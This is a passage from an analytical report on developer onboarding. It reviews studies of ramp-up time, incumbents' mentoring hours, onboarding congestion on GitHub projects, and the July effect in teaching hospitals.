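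More recent evidence from Microsoft is more favorable to early milestones. Houck and colleagues describe an experiment in which an organization of about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial first pull request. Their first pull request came 30% sooner, as one would expect, and they also made 23% more pull requests over their first twelve months than a control group. In interviews, they said the first change had made them set up their computers, learn the tools and pick up the team's language.

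This doesn't directly contradict the weak correlations, because Rastogi and colleagues compared people who happened to start early or late, while the experiment changed how they started. The experiment also measured total pull requests over a year rather than ramp-up time. People who begin with a tiny change may keep dividing their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the total without increasing output. Houck and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how they were assigned, so the 23% deserves some caution.

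Microsoft aims for new hires to make their first pull request within seven days and their tenth within the next few weeks. Houck and colleagues say that by the tenth, they have a better than 50% chance of predicting a new hire's pattern of coding output over the following two years. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many patterns they distinguish. How soon a new hire reaches the tenth also depends partly on incumbents, who have to find time to review each change.

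### What newcomers said helped or slowed them

Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 1,189 Microsoft developers who had been at the company for six to 13 months, and 411 replied in full. Their answers are opinions rather than measurements, but they are better informed than personnel officers' estimates because the respondents had recently gone through ramp-up themselves.

Missing documentation was the clearest obstacle to a first check-in. Of the 405 people whose answers the paper counts, 267 said it lengthened the time. Getting access and permissions was a common problem in all seven product groups that replied to the survey, and working on code that depended on other people's work was common in six. In written comments, respondents added that documents were scattered or out of date and that setting up a computer took a long time. They mentioned mentors most often, and those without one reported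 losing a lot of time.

Respondents said that knowing the programming languages and tools beforehand and asking questions without waiting for help were useful for ramp-up as a whole. The most common answer in four of the seven groups was that a mentor strongly shortened ramp-up, but in two others it was that a mentor strongly lengthened it.

Oddly, seventy-five people replied that a lack of documentation shortened the time to their first check-in. The scale ran from "strong increase" to "strong decrease" in time, so an increase was bad, and some respondents may have read it the other way round. The answers on training are also inconsistent. Most groups answered that preparatory tasks and training programs lengthened ramp-up, while written comments praised boot camps as very helpful. Both could be true if a boot camp teaches people something useful but takes them away from their own project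 for a few weeks.

In written comments, respondents credited colleagues who had recently ramped up with doing the most to shorten a newcomer's ramp-up. These colleagues remember what confused them, and their time may be less valuable to the team than that of its most senior member. Respondents also found that joining just after a product release lengthened ramp-up because there was little code to write, so the measured delay in those cases has little to do with how fast anyone learns.

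### Google's ramp-up metrics

In *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (2023), Green, Jaspan and colleagues at Google sought a way to tell whether a change in training made new engineers productive sooner. DX's newsletter article about the paper, *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, describes how they chose their measures.

The researchers began with logs from the tools engineers use during a working day and narrowed a longer list of possible metrics to three. They then asked new engineers how ramped up they felt on 17 key engineering tasks and compared the ratings of more than 3,000 of them with the logs. Two of the metrics were consistent with the ratings: normalized active coding time per line of code and the normalized number of lines submitted. As engineers gained tenure, they coded faster, submitted more lines and rated themselves as more ramped up.

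Self-ratings let engineers at Google, who do very different jobs, take the demands of their own job into account. They also avoided ranking engineers against one another, which might have tempted them to manipulate the numbers.

The agreement between logs and ratings only moderately supports the metrics. People usually feel more confident and submit more code after six months than after one, and two measures that both rise with time will agree to some extent even if neither measures useful output well. The ratings do rule out a metric that moves in the wrong direction.

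Green and colleagues warn that the metrics are "highly erratic and noisy on an individual level" and should never be used to judge one person. An engineer may spend two weeks finding a fault that takes one line to fix, then add 2,000 lines of routine code in a day. These swings mostly cancel out in a large group. If the random variation in one engineer's count is as large as the count itself, the variation in the average of 100 engineers is about a tenth as large. A team that hires two people a year has too few newcomers to average over, so it can't use Google's metrics to decide whether one of them has ramped up and will have to rely on judgment about the work.

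The researchers tested the metrics on the sudden move to remote onboarding at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Engineers who joined remotely took about three to six weeks longer to ramp up. This difference is among the most concrete durations measured in the literature on developers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of working from home. Newcomers in 2020 were also coping with closed schools and general anxiety, and their colleagues had never trained anyone remotely. A company that has planned for remote newcomers might lose less time.

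Based on a survey of 267 Microsoft engineers who joined during the pandemic, Rodeghero (2022) recommends that remote teams keep cameras on by default, explain the organization chart, schedule a meeting between the newcomer and every team member, and assign both an onboarding buddy and a technical mentor. Most of these steps replace contact that people in an office get without arranging it, which suggests that the lack of such contact accounted for some of the ramp-up time. New engineers at Google also named finding expertise as one of the three main obstacles to ramping up, along with learning new technology and poor documentation.

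The pandemic also affected incumbents' output. According to Houck and colleagues, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% in the first two months of mandatory remote work. When incumbents speed up, a newcomer who learns as fast as before takes longer to match them. A study comparing the two groups would then report a longer ramp-up even if onboarding were no worse.

### What the durations can be used for

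A fixed date such as day 90 is a poor test of whether a developer is fully productive. Drawing on 41 interviews at four Swedish software companies, Herath, Ahmad and Gustavsson (2026) recommend in *Onboarding Newcomers in Large-Scale Agile Projects* that plans be based on competency rather than time. For example, a team might reduce mentoring once the newcomer can get a change through review without help, and hand over a whole component only after the newcomer has fixed several bugs in it. The team can still use published ramp-up times for planning if it picks the measure closest to the work it needs done.

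The ramp-up studies by Zhou and Mockus, Rastogi and colleagues, and Google all predate everyday use of AI coding agents, which can write and test code from a written request. A newcomer with an agent may match an incumbent's line count in the first week without understanding the code, so line counts and check-ins are now weaker signs of learning. Houck and colleagues expect the meaning of a pull request to change as developers write specifications and software generates the code. They also report that an AI onboarding tool cut the time to a first pull request by 65%, but a first pull request was already a poor guide to full productivity before such tools existed.

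| Study | Measure | Duration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Mockus | Tasks finished per month | A few months in three small and medium projects; up to 12 months in a large one | Counts easy and hard tasks alike |
| Zhou and Mockus | Output adjusted for difficulty | Still rising after three years | Depends partly on whom managers trust with hard tasks |
| Rastogi and colleagues (2015) | Check-ins, lines and files changed, compared with the median existing employee | No months given; files took roughly twice as long as check-ins | Withholds time units and compares all levels of seniority with one median |
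| Rastogi and colleagues (2017) | The same measures, by location and past internship | No months given; ramp-up 4–10% shorter for US hires and former interns | Percentages can't show whether a head start fades |
| Green and colleagues | Coding time per line and lines submitted, checked against self-ratings | Three to six weeks longer with remote onboarding | Other effects of the pandemic; too noisy for individuals |
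| Houck and colleagues | Time to first pull request; pull requests in the first year | First pull request 30% sooner with a trivial task; no ramp-up time | Few details of the experiment |
| Sim and Holt | Interviews about settling in | None | Relies on newcomers' own accounts |
| Begel and Simon | Direct observation of daily work | None | Eight graduates at one company |

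## How much time incumbents spend on newcomers

Version control logs show a newcomer's progress but not the hours colleagues spend on it. Labor economists have asked employers to estimate those hours. American employers' estimates average 76 to 92 hours per hire in the first three months, or about a sixth of one incumbent's working time, and German employers' estimates are a good deal higher. For software engineers, the best evidence comes from a retailer where experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, though this reflects only part of the productivity lost to a newcomer.

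### Hours reported by American employers

In the 1982 Employment Opportunity Pilot Project survey, interviewers asked American employers how many hours managers and supervisors had spent "away from other activities" giving the last worker hired individual training or extra supervision during that worker's first three months. They asked separately about co-workers' hours. Barron, Berger and Black (1997), in *On-the-Job Training*, compare the answers with those from a 1992 survey for the Small Business Administration, which used almost the same questions.

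Managers and supervisors spent an average of 49 hours on each hire in 1982 and 59 in 1992. Co-workers spent 26 hours in 1982 and 33 in 1992. The total was about 76 hours in the 1982 survey and 92 in the 1992 survey. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in three months, so the mentoring load (m) was 15% of one incumbent's time in 1982 and 18% in 1992.

These loads exclude formal courses, which took 12 to 17 hours per hire, and the 41 to 55 hours that newcomers spent watching other people work. Watching mostly takes the newcomer's own time, though the person being watched probably works more slowly.

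The typical hire took up less of incumbents' time than the averages suggest. Among hires who received any informal training from managers, the median was 30 hours in both surveys, but in 1992 a tenth of them received 160 hours or more, a load of at least 31% from managers alone. Half the employers estimated that someone with no experience of the job would need no more than six or seven weeks to become fully trained. Engineers and researchers are probably nearer the upper end of the range, although the surveys can't confirm this.

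The three-month limit also leaves out some of the training. In 1992, informal training from managers lasted at least 12 weeks for 22% of hires, and Barron and colleagues conclude that the surveys understate the total.

Incumbents spend the most time teaching newcomers early on. Bishop (1994), in *The Impact of Previous Training on Productivity and Wages*, reports a 1987 survey of American small-business owners, who recalled that they or their employees spent an average of 18.4 hours training and closely supervising a new hire in the first week and 54.6 hours over the next six months. That is 46% of a 40-hour week in the first week and about 5% on average after that. The invented example at the start of this report began at a similar level, 40%, but took five months to reach zero. Bishop counted many blank answers as zero hours, which probably lowered the averages.

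Managers and supervisors, whose time usually costs more than co-workers' time, did about two-thirds of the informal teaching in both larger surveys. To combine the 1982 hours into one index, Bishop assumed that a supervisor's hour was worth 1.5 co-worker hours. If a co-worker's hour is worth the same as a fully productive hire's, this gives a supervisor weight (w) of 1.5, which raises the load from 15% to 19% in 1982 and from 18% to 23% in 1992. Nobody measured the 1.5, and it may be much too low for a team that depends on one senior specialist.

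Hires with relevant experience needed less training. Bishop compared pairs of workers hired by the same firm for the same job. Training costs were about a third lower for a worker with five years of relevant experience than for one with five years of other work. Those costs include the newcomer's own time, so the saving in incumbents' time could be larger or smaller.

### Are newcomers a net drain at first?

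The 1982 survey suggests that in ordinary jobs, newcomers are only briefly the net drain that Rollag and colleagues described. Employers rated each new hire's output on a scale from zero, for none, to 100, for the most that any employee in the position could produce. At the firms that described two hires, the average rating was 49 for the first two weeks and 65 for the next eleven weeks.

Newcomers' rated output averaged about 62% of the best worker's over three months, while incumbents lost 15% to 19% of one person's time. Even if the ratings were double the true output, the average newcomer would have added more than incumbents lost. In the first week, however, the small-business owners' load of 46% roughly cancels out the newcomers' rating of 49. This fits the sales data from the Chinese menswear stores, where new hires added little to sales in their first week.

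The ratings are employers' judgments, and because the scale stops at zero, it cannot record a newcomer whose mistakes cost more than their work is worth. In a job that takes a year to learn, a newcomer could easily start well below zero.

### How reliable are the hours?

All these hours are guesses by survey respondents, often about someone hired many months earlier. In *How Well Do We Measure Training?*, Barron, Berger and Black (1997) asked employers and the workers they had hired the same questions. Employers reported 25% more hours of training than the workers did. If the workers were right and the gap applies equally to informal teaching, the American loads fall to about 12% and 14%.

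It isn't obvious whether managers or new hires report training time more accurately. A manager remembers the time lost to a new hire, but the new hire may not have thought of extra supervision as training. In the small firms that dominated the 1982 survey, the respondent was usually the owner or manager, who may well have done some of the teaching. Barron and colleagues found large errors in individual answers but no sign that the errors varied systematically with the kind of firm or worker, so comparisons between groups of hires are more reliable than the number of hours reported for any one job.

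### Swiss and German estimates in weeks of wages

European surveys usually express hiring costs as weeks of a skilled worker's wages. Blatter and colleagues put the average Swiss cost at 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on firm size, and found that one more hire could cost up to 24 weeks' wages when a firm was already hiring many people. Muehlemann and Pfeifer estimated just over eight weeks' wages for Germany, about a third of it for recruiting. Neither total can be converted into time spent mentoring, because the Swiss one combines recruiting with adaptation and the German one leaves out teaching.

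Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, separate the cost of colleagues' teaching from other hiring costs. They estimate that a skilled hire in Switzerland costs about 16 weeks of wages. Recruiting accounts for 21% of this (3.4 weeks), the newcomer's low initial productivity and formal training for 53% (8.5 weeks), and colleagues' informal instruction for the remaining 26% (about 4.2 weeks).

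The weekly load on colleagues depends on how long the teaching lasts. According to Muehlemann and Pfeifer, employers in both Germany and Switzerland report that a skilled hire takes 3.75 months on average to become fully productive. If colleagues spread 4.2 weeks of teaching over that period, the load is about 26% of one full-time worker's time.

Aepli and colleagues provide later figures for both countries. In the 2016 Swiss survey, incumbents' time cost 3,500 to 3,900 euros per hire, or about three weeks of a skilled worker's wages. In the 2017–18 German survey, it cost 5,000 to 5,800 euros, which equals eight and a half to ten weeks of wages because German wages in the survey were less than half the Swiss ones. Spread over 3.75 months, this is 18–19% of a skilled worker's time in Switzerland and 52–60% in Germany.

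The German load is hard to take literally, since it would mean that a skilled hire uses more than half of a colleague's time for nearly four months. The standard deviation (8,500 to 9,500 euros) is well above the mean, so a few very expensive hires probably raise the average. Aepli and colleagues also value the teaching at the wage of whoever did it. If managers who earn one and a half times a skilled worker's wage did all of it, ten weeks of a skilled worker's wages would pay for less than seven weeks of their time. The load in hours would then be lower, but the higher figure would be closer to what the teaching cost the firm.

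The load on incumbents in Germany is about three times that in Switzerland, although Aepli and colleagues used the same formula for both countries. The newcomers' own lost output was similar, at about eight weeks of wages in Switzerland and six to seven in Germany. German workers change jobs less often, so their employers have more reason to invest in teaching them. The difference may also come from the survey method, since German employers answered in person and Swiss employers filled in an online questionnaire.

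| Source | Incumbents' time per hire | Period | Implied mentoring load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and colleagues, US, 1982 | 76 hours | First three months | 15% |
| Barron and colleagues, US, 1992 | 92 hours | First three months | 18% |
| Bishop, US small businesses, 1987 | 18 hours, then 55 hours | First week, then six months | 46%, then 5% |
| Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, Switzerland | 4.2 weeks of wages | 3.75 months (assumed) | 26% |
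| Aepli and colleagues, Switzerland, 2016 | About 3 weeks of wages | 3.75 months (assumed) | 18–19% |
| Aepli and colleagues, Germany, 2017–18 | 8.5–10 weeks of wages | 3.75 months (assumed) | 52–60% |

Apart from the German figures, the average loads over the first three or four months range from 15% to 26%. They are useful for checking the mentoring loads assumed in models of team growth. They all describe the average hire, so they can't show what happens when several newcomers share one mentor.

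### Software engineers who sat with their teams

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais used company records to study how experienced engineers' output changes when they are better placed to help others. The records covered software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. The engineers were 29 years old on average and had been at the company for only 1.4 years, so there was plenty to teach.

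Before the pandemic, some teams at the headquarters sat together in one building, and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split depended largely on chance, such as whether a nearby desk was free when somebody joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked remotely and this difference disappeared. Emanuel and colleagues compared how the two kinds of team changed, which removes the influence of anything that affected both equally, such as the general disruption of the pandemic.

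Colleagues review each change an engineer makes to the company's code. While the offices were open, engineers on co-located teams received 24% more review comments per change than those on split teams. Most of this gap disappeared after the offices closed. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, which suggests that sitting together was the cause. Engineers with less than 16 months at the company lost the most feedback, and the lost comments came mainly from colleagues who had been there longer.

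Experienced engineers' own output, by contrast, was lower when they sat with their teammates. Before the closures, engineers with at least 16 months at the company wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month on co-located teams than on split ones. After the closures, those from co-located teams gained 0.58 programs a month relative to those from split teams.

The loss of 0.76 programs a month was probably a much smaller share of a senior engineer's work than the average engineer's 1.8 programs a month at the time suggests. The records behind that average cover only the company's main body of code. Later records, which cover all of its code, show an average of 7.8 programs a month.

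Less mentoring may not explain all of the senior engineers' gain, because newer engineers on co-located teams also gained after the closures, by 0.30 programs a month. They had not been writing fewer programs than their counterparts before. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that the earlier feedback had made them more skilled. If instead something else about the closures raised output for everyone on the formerly co-located teams, only about half of the senior engineers' gain would be due to less mentoring.

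### The return to the office

The company later required its engineers to return to the office two days a week in 2022 and three in 2023. By then the headquarters had a single building, so Emanuel and colleagues compared teams based entirely there with teams that had members in other cities or working remotely. The first mandate had little effect on attendance, which averaged 0.6 days a week, but attendance rose to 1.9 days after the second.

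After the second mandate, engineers on co-located teams wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month than those on distributed teams, a difference of 11.7%. Engineers on both kinds of team came to the office about equally often, on 41% and 39% of weekdays, so commuting and office noise can't easily explain the gap. The main difference was that, on an average day, an engineer on a co-located team was in the office with 27% of the team, compared with 13% on a distributed team.

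Experienced engineers accounted for the drop, though the evidence is clearer for age than for time at the company. Engineers aged 29 or over wrote 1.4 fewer programs a month on co-located teams, while younger engineers showed no detectable difference. Among engineers with longer service, Emanuel and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the gap since the earlier periods. This weakens the evidence on incumbents, who can be any age. The overall estimate also depends on the comparison period. The gap widened by 1.06 programs relative to the first mandate, but by a statistically insignificant 0.60 relative to the closures.

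In return, the company got better code. After the second mandate, engineers on co-located teams were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug, which the study defines as a change that is immediately and completely reversed. Such bugs occurred in 3.5% of programs. The improvement was 2.7 points for engineers with less than 16 months at the company. Co-located engineers also added fewer files that were deleted within six months.

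At seven or eight programs a month, 1.4 percentage points is about one fewer bug per engineer every ten months, but also about nine fewer programs written over the same period. On those numbers alone, sitting together looks like a poor trade unless a bug in the company's live code is very expensive. The case for it depends largely on whether the learning lasts. There is some evidence that it does, because engineers who had been on co-located teams before 2020 still introduced fewer bugs when everyone worked remotely. However, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant among engineers who were then working on the same team.

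The company also lost some of the people it had taught. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers from co-located teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of those from split teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the engineers from co-located teams and a sixth of those from split teams had left.

### Why this is not the whole cost of a newcomer

The comparison teams also had newcomers, so the study measures only the effect of sitting together. As an invented example, suppose a senior engineer would write ten programs a month with no newcomer to help, eight with a newcomer in another building and seven with the same newcomer at the next desk. The study would find a loss of one program a month, but the full loss is three. To measure the full loss, researchers would have to compare similar teams with and without a new hire.

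The estimate still can't be treated as a minimum, because people who sit together also lose time in ways unrelated to newcomers, such as chatting, eating lunch and helping colleagues who are already fully productive. Dividing the estimate by the number of newcomers wouldn't give a mentoring load, either.

The written comments account for very little of the lost time. Losing proximity cut feedback by about 27 words per program, so an engineer who submitted two programs a month would have received some 50 fewer words a month, which a reviewer could type in a couple of minutes. If mentoring explains the drop in senior engineers' output, most of it must consist of reading code closely and talking to people in person, which the records don't capture. One senior engineer at the company found the explanation convincing. She told the researchers she had felt more productive at home but had worried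 that this was because she was mentoring less.

A newcomer can also change how incumbents work with each other. The retailer's teams usually held a meeting online if even one member could not attend in person. In 16 teams whose members had all sat together, the new hire could not get a desk nearby. The original members still sat together, but they then exchanged about 1.7 fewer comments per program than members of teams whose new hire didn't change the seating. The estimate is imprecise, and a survey of mentoring hours would not capture this kind of loss.

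### Interruptions and review queues

Teaching a newcomer for an hour takes more of an incumbent's time when the hour is split into short interruptions. Suppose a newcomer asks twelve questions a week, each takes five minutes to answer, and the incumbent needs another ten minutes to get back into the interrupted task. The incumbent loses three hours, but would probably report only the one spent answering if a survey asked about hours spent away from normal work. The ten minutes is an assumption. The actual time would be close to zero for a shop assistant between customers and possibly much longer for someone in the middle of a proof.

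Reviews cause delays as well as taking up hours. At the retailer, two people typically reviewed each program, and on co-located teams before the closures, comments took an average of 16 hours to arrive. If an incumbent spends only one hour a day on reviews and experienced colleagues already send an hour's worth, a newcomer who adds half an hour's worth a day creates a five-hour backlog after ten working days. Anyone who then requests a review has to wait five days, but the mentoring load appears to be zero because the incumbent has spent no extra time.

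Hour counts can also overstate the lost output. If an incumbent helps a newcomer in the afternoon and finishes her own work that evening, she gives up leisure, but the team's output doesn't fall. A team can absorb a few weeks of this, but planning on it for a ramp-up of six months or more is risky.

### What mentors get back

A count of hours also leaves out what mentors may gain from teaching. Explaining a system can expose its faults, and a newcomer who has learned to fix a component will take over some of the mentor's repairs. The retailer's records show little sign of a quick benefit, though. Experienced engineers also received more comments on their own code when they sat with their team, but the quality of that code was about the same in co-located and distributed teams.

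Mentors at the retailer may even have lost out by teaching. Managers expected engineers to review code when asked, but the company didn't explicitly reward detailed comments, because engineers could have earned the reward with superficial ones. Pay depended on an engineer's performance relative to the rest of the team, so an engineer who wrote fewer programs because she was teaching could look worse than a colleague who avoided it. Emanuel and colleagues argue that personal ties between people who sit together may encourage mentoring when incentives are weak. A company that relies on goodwill may get too little mentoring, or get most of it from a few generous people.

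### Mentors in open-source projects

The employer surveys and the retailer's records don't cover open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. Many of the people who review newcomers' changes are volunteers, so the same number of hours can take a much larger share of their available time. If three newcomers each need two hours of help in a week, that takes 15% of a full-time employee's 40-hour week, but 60% of the time of a volunteer who has ten hours a week for the project.

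The return on a mentor's time is also less certain, because a volunteer newcomer can contribute one change and never come back. Public project records show how many comments and changes a mentor made, but not how long the mentor spent reading or whether they would otherwise have been writing code. If a mentor made fewer changes while helping a newcomer, that would be some evidence of what the mentor gives up, but volunteers also slow down for other reasons, such as a new job or a new baby.

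## What happens when many newcomers join at once

Suppose four people start in the same month and the only incumbent who can teach them has ten hours a week to spare. Either each newcomer gets two and a half hours of help a week, or the incumbent gives up more of her own work. Newcomers who get less help may take longer to become productive, or may never do so. Congestion is this fall in each newcomer's chance or speed of becoming productive as the newcomer ratio rises.

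The most direct estimate comes from open-source software, where having many newcomers at once appears to hold each of them back slightly. A newcomer's chance of becoming an established contributor is about 47% when newcomers are rare and 39% when they slightly outnumber incumbents. Studies of hospitals and shops measure how arrivals affect a whole group's output, but the newcomers usually replace experienced people who have just left, so it is harder to tell whether the arrivals or the departures caused any loss.

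### A model of congestion

Bloesch and Weber (2023), in *Congestion in Onboarding Workers and Sticky R&D*, set out to explain why companies change their research spending so slowly. Their answer is that research depends on experienced staff, and a company cannot turn a large batch of new hires into experienced staff all at once. Their model gives the number of incumbents in the next period as

incumbents next period = (1 − d) × S + ρ(J/S) × J

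Here S is the current number of incumbents, J is the number of newcomers, and d is the share of incumbents who leave during the period. The probability that a newcomer succeeds, ρ (rho), depends on the newcomer ratio, J/S. Suppose a team of 20 incumbents loses 8% of them in a quarter and takes on five newcomers, of whom 45% succeed. On average, it ends the quarter with 18.4 + 2.25, or about 20.7, incumbents. With congestion, ρ falls as the ratio rises, so ten newcomers would yield fewer than twice as many new incumbents as five.

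Bloesch and Weber prefer the explanation that incumbents have a fixed amount of time for teaching, which does less good when they spread it over more people. They also mention that incumbents may instead need the time to find out which newcomers they can trust to work alone. The difference matters in practice because better documentation could replace some of the teaching, but incumbents could not learn from it whom to trust.

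In the model, newcomers produce nothing until they succeed, but teaching them doesn't reduce the incumbents' output. A real team that taught more to maintain its newcomers' success rate would lose some of its incumbents' output, which the equation omits.

### Newcomers on 36,537 software projects

To estimate ρ, Bloesch and Weber used public records up to mid-2019 from GitHub, a website where developers store code and review each other's changes. They kept the 36,537 open-source projects with at least 100 accepted pull requests and removed automated accounts.

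They first checked how long people take to settle in on a project. Using about 10.9 million accepted changes, they followed the same person on the same project over time and allowed for how long that person had been on GitHub. The time between submitting a change and getting it accepted fell steeply over the first six months, then roughly leveled off. All the estimates lie between about six and eight days, so the improvement is about two days at most. Reviewers' comments per change also declined for six months before leveling off.

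Approval time is an imperfect measure of productivity, since a reviewer may approve a change faster because the code is better or because she has come to trust its author. Bloesch and Weber accept both explanations. They also point out that experienced contributors take on harder changes, which need longer reviews, so the true improvement is probably larger than measured.

They counted a newcomer as successful if the person stayed active on the project for at least six months or began to review other people's code. This is a loose definition. They measured staying as the time between a person's first and last recorded activity, so somebody who fixed one bug in January and another in August counts as a success, as does somebody who commented once on another person's change. But a developer who fixed the one bug that bothered her and left satisfied counts as a failure, and most newcomers contributed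 exactly once.

The main analysis covers about 1.04 million cases of a person joining a project. Bloesch and Weber grouped these cases by the newcomer ratio in the month of joining and estimated how the success rate changed with the ratio on a given project, allowing for the calendar year, the age of the newcomer's account and a steady trend over each project's life. The success rate fell from about 0.47 to 0.39 as the ratio rose from just above zero to 1.1. It also fell when they used either half of the definition alone, and when they compared the same person's results on different projects, although that comparison lost about a third of the cases.

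The decline is uneven, with success jumping at exactly one newcomer per incumbent and again at exactly two. Bloesch and Weber think one-on-one attention is especially helpful. However, a ratio of exactly one is most likely when a project has one newcomer and one incumbent, so that jump may be due more to the group's tiny size than to attention.

### Is the slope 0.07 or 0.7?

The equation for the success rate in Bloesch and Weber's text gives a slope ten times too large. The equation is 0.47 minus 0.7 times the newcomer ratio, both there and in their May 2023 draft, but the slope should be 0.07. The success rate falls from 0.47 to 0.39 as the ratio rises by 1.1, which is about 0.07 per unit, and the label on the plotted line and the calibration of their economic model both use 0.07. Their appendix reports slopes of 0.064, 0.067 and 0.075 for projects with at least 100, 120 and 200 accepted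 changes.

The model also couldn't work with the larger slope of 0.7. Bloesch and Weber assume that 8% of incumbents leave each quarter. At that slope, a team could add at most 7.9% to its incumbents in a quarter, so every team would shrink however many people it hired.

The table applies both slopes to a team of 20 incumbents.

| Newcomers | Newcomer ratio | New incumbents if the slope is 0.07 | New incumbents if the slope is 0.7 |
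|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

With the misprinted slope, the yield peaks at a ratio of about one third, and a team that hires more people than that ends up with fewer new incumbents. A manager who believed it would never let a team of 20 take on more than seven people. With the correct slope, more newcomers still yield more incumbents at every ratio Bloesch and Weber plotted. The line wouldn't peak until a ratio of about 3.4, far outside the range it was fitted to. (The paper gives 5.6 for this peak, but that figure belongs to a flatter line.)

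Extending the analysis to ratios above two gives the flatter line, whose best fit is 0.45 minus 0.04 times the ratio. The true relationship probably falls faster at first and then flattens. Bloesch and Weber prefer the steeper line because most companies have far fewer newcomers than incumbents.

Even a mild slope makes hiring everyone at once somewhat wasteful. If no incumbents leave, a group of 20 that takes on 20 newcomers together gains eight new incumbents. It could gain about the same number by taking on nine newcomers and then, once those have succeeded or left, another nine. Hiring in two rounds requires 18 newcomers instead of 20 but takes twice as long. In Bloesch and Weber's model, this is why companies expand slowly after good news and keep experienced staff after bad news.

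### Crowding or something else?

The estimate would be misleading if something that affects success also changed the newcomer ratio. Bloesch and Weber worry mainly that more people join a project when it is easy to join, which would raise the ratio and the success rate together and hide some of the congestion. They consider this a smaller problem in open source than in companies, because maintainers have little control over when people join. Few managers would choose to have newcomers outnumber incumbents, yet this happened in up to a quarter of the monthly observations.

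The bias could also go the other way. A burst of publicity might bring in dozens of users who each want to fix one thing and then leave. The ratio would rise and the success rate would fall even if incumbents had plenty of time for everyone. When a project is dying, the ratio also rises because incumbents leave, and newcomers have less reason to stay. Allowing for a steady trend removes only part of this bias. The downward slope is decent evidence of congestion, but its size could be wrong in either direction.

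### Do volunteers tell us about paid hires?

Most contributors to these projects don't work for the project's owner. But Bloesch and Weber describe them as mainly professional developers who improve tools they use in their own jobs, and cite a survey in which the median GitHub user was 29 and had eight years of experience. Companies review code in much the same way as these projects do.

Bloesch and Weber argue that people put more effort into onboarding when somebody pays them for it, so a company's success rate should be higher than 47%, but that the slope should still be informative. They are surely right about the success rate, since a company that lost more than half its hires within months would have to change how it recruits.

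The slope is harder to apply to companies. A volunteer who waits a week for a review may give up, but an employee will keep coming to work. Congestion in a company is therefore more likely to lengthen ramp-up time than to make people leave, and the GitHub estimate doesn't measure how quickly successful newcomers learn. A manager can also order incumbents to spend more time teaching, which would flatten the slope but leave incumbents less time for their own work. But a paid hire usually has to learn much more than someone who came to fix a bug, which could make the slope steeper.

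Paid newcomers can also struggle to progress. Bloesch and Weber cite a study of the telecommunications company Ericsson, where 38% of newcomers needed more than a month to get used to the company's way of developing software. Most never moved beyond the testing tasks they started with.

The proportional decline is probably the part of the estimate most useful to a company. The success rate is about 15% lower at one newcomer per incumbent than when the ratio is near zero. Applying that figure to paid staff is an assumption, because nobody has measured this relationship inside a company.

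### New doctors every July

Teaching hospitals offer evidence from paid work because they take in a large group of newcomers on a fixed date. Around July 1 in the United States, new medical graduates start as residents (doctors in training), the most senior residents leave, and everyone in between moves up a year. The US health agency AHRQ puts the number of trainees at more than 100,000. Since the date has nothing to do with how well a hospital is doing, researchers can treat the changeover as a natural experiment.

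In *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, Huckman and Barro (2005) used patient records from roughly 700 American hospitals per year from 1993 to 2001. Death rates and lengths of stay vary with the seasons at all hospitals, so Huckman and Barro compared the change from April–May to July–August at teaching hospitals with the change at hospitals that have few or no residents. They adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses and similar risks.

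At major teaching hospitals, which have at least one resident for every four beds, the average stay rose by 0.11 days, or about 2%, relative to the comparison hospitals. The death rate rose by 0.12 percentage points, or about 4% of the usual rate. At hospitals with fewer residents per bed, the average stay rose by about 1%, with no clear change in the death rate. The effects shrank over the autumn but lasted until about the end of the year, which suggests the new residents and those in new roles took around six months to learn their jobs.

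Huckman and Barro checked whether healthier patients avoid teaching hospitals in July, which would leave those hospitals with sicker ones. Admissions didn't fall, and the share of patients transferred from other hospitals didn't change. The rise in deaths was also larger among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, whom residents are more likely to treat. That is consistent with the changeover causing the rise, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

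Later reviews cast doubt on the increase in deaths. John Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies for *July effect* (2011). According to UCSF (2011), Young's university, they found higher mortality and less efficient care in July but could not estimate the size of the risk because the studies' methods differed so much. A decade later, *Reassessing the July Effect*, by Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues, covered 113 studies, 92 of which reported no effect. The pooled odds ratio for death was 1.01, where 1 means no difference (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05).

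Huckman and Barro's estimate for major teaching hospitals corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.04, just inside that interval. The 92 null results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the studies were too small to detect a 4% change. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work*, a study of the similar August changeover in England, makes this criticism of studies that covered only one or a few hospitals. Even a study with many patients can have this problem if few of them die. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* found an odds ratio of 1.10 among patients with internal bleeding, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.40, which is consistent with anything from a sizable benefit to serious harm.

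The effect may also be limited to high-risk patients. Anupam Jena, who studied heart attacks, told The Boston Globe that his team found higher July mortality among these patients but not among low-risk ones. Cheryl Zogg told the newspaper that hospitals have enough supervision and safeguards to prevent major harm.

If supervision does protect patients, it takes up experienced doctors' time and should reduce efficiency. The evidence for that is somewhat stronger. In Zogg and colleagues' review, the studies that found an effect commonly found lower efficiency. *July Phenomenon Impacts Efficiency of Emergency Care* (Bahl and Hixson, 2019) found that emergency residents saw 15.8% more patients in May and June than in July and August, so output in the first two months of the training year was about 14% below its level in the last two. This is close to a direct measure of output, though the number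 of patients who come in may also differ between spring and summer.

### Arrivals, departures and supervision

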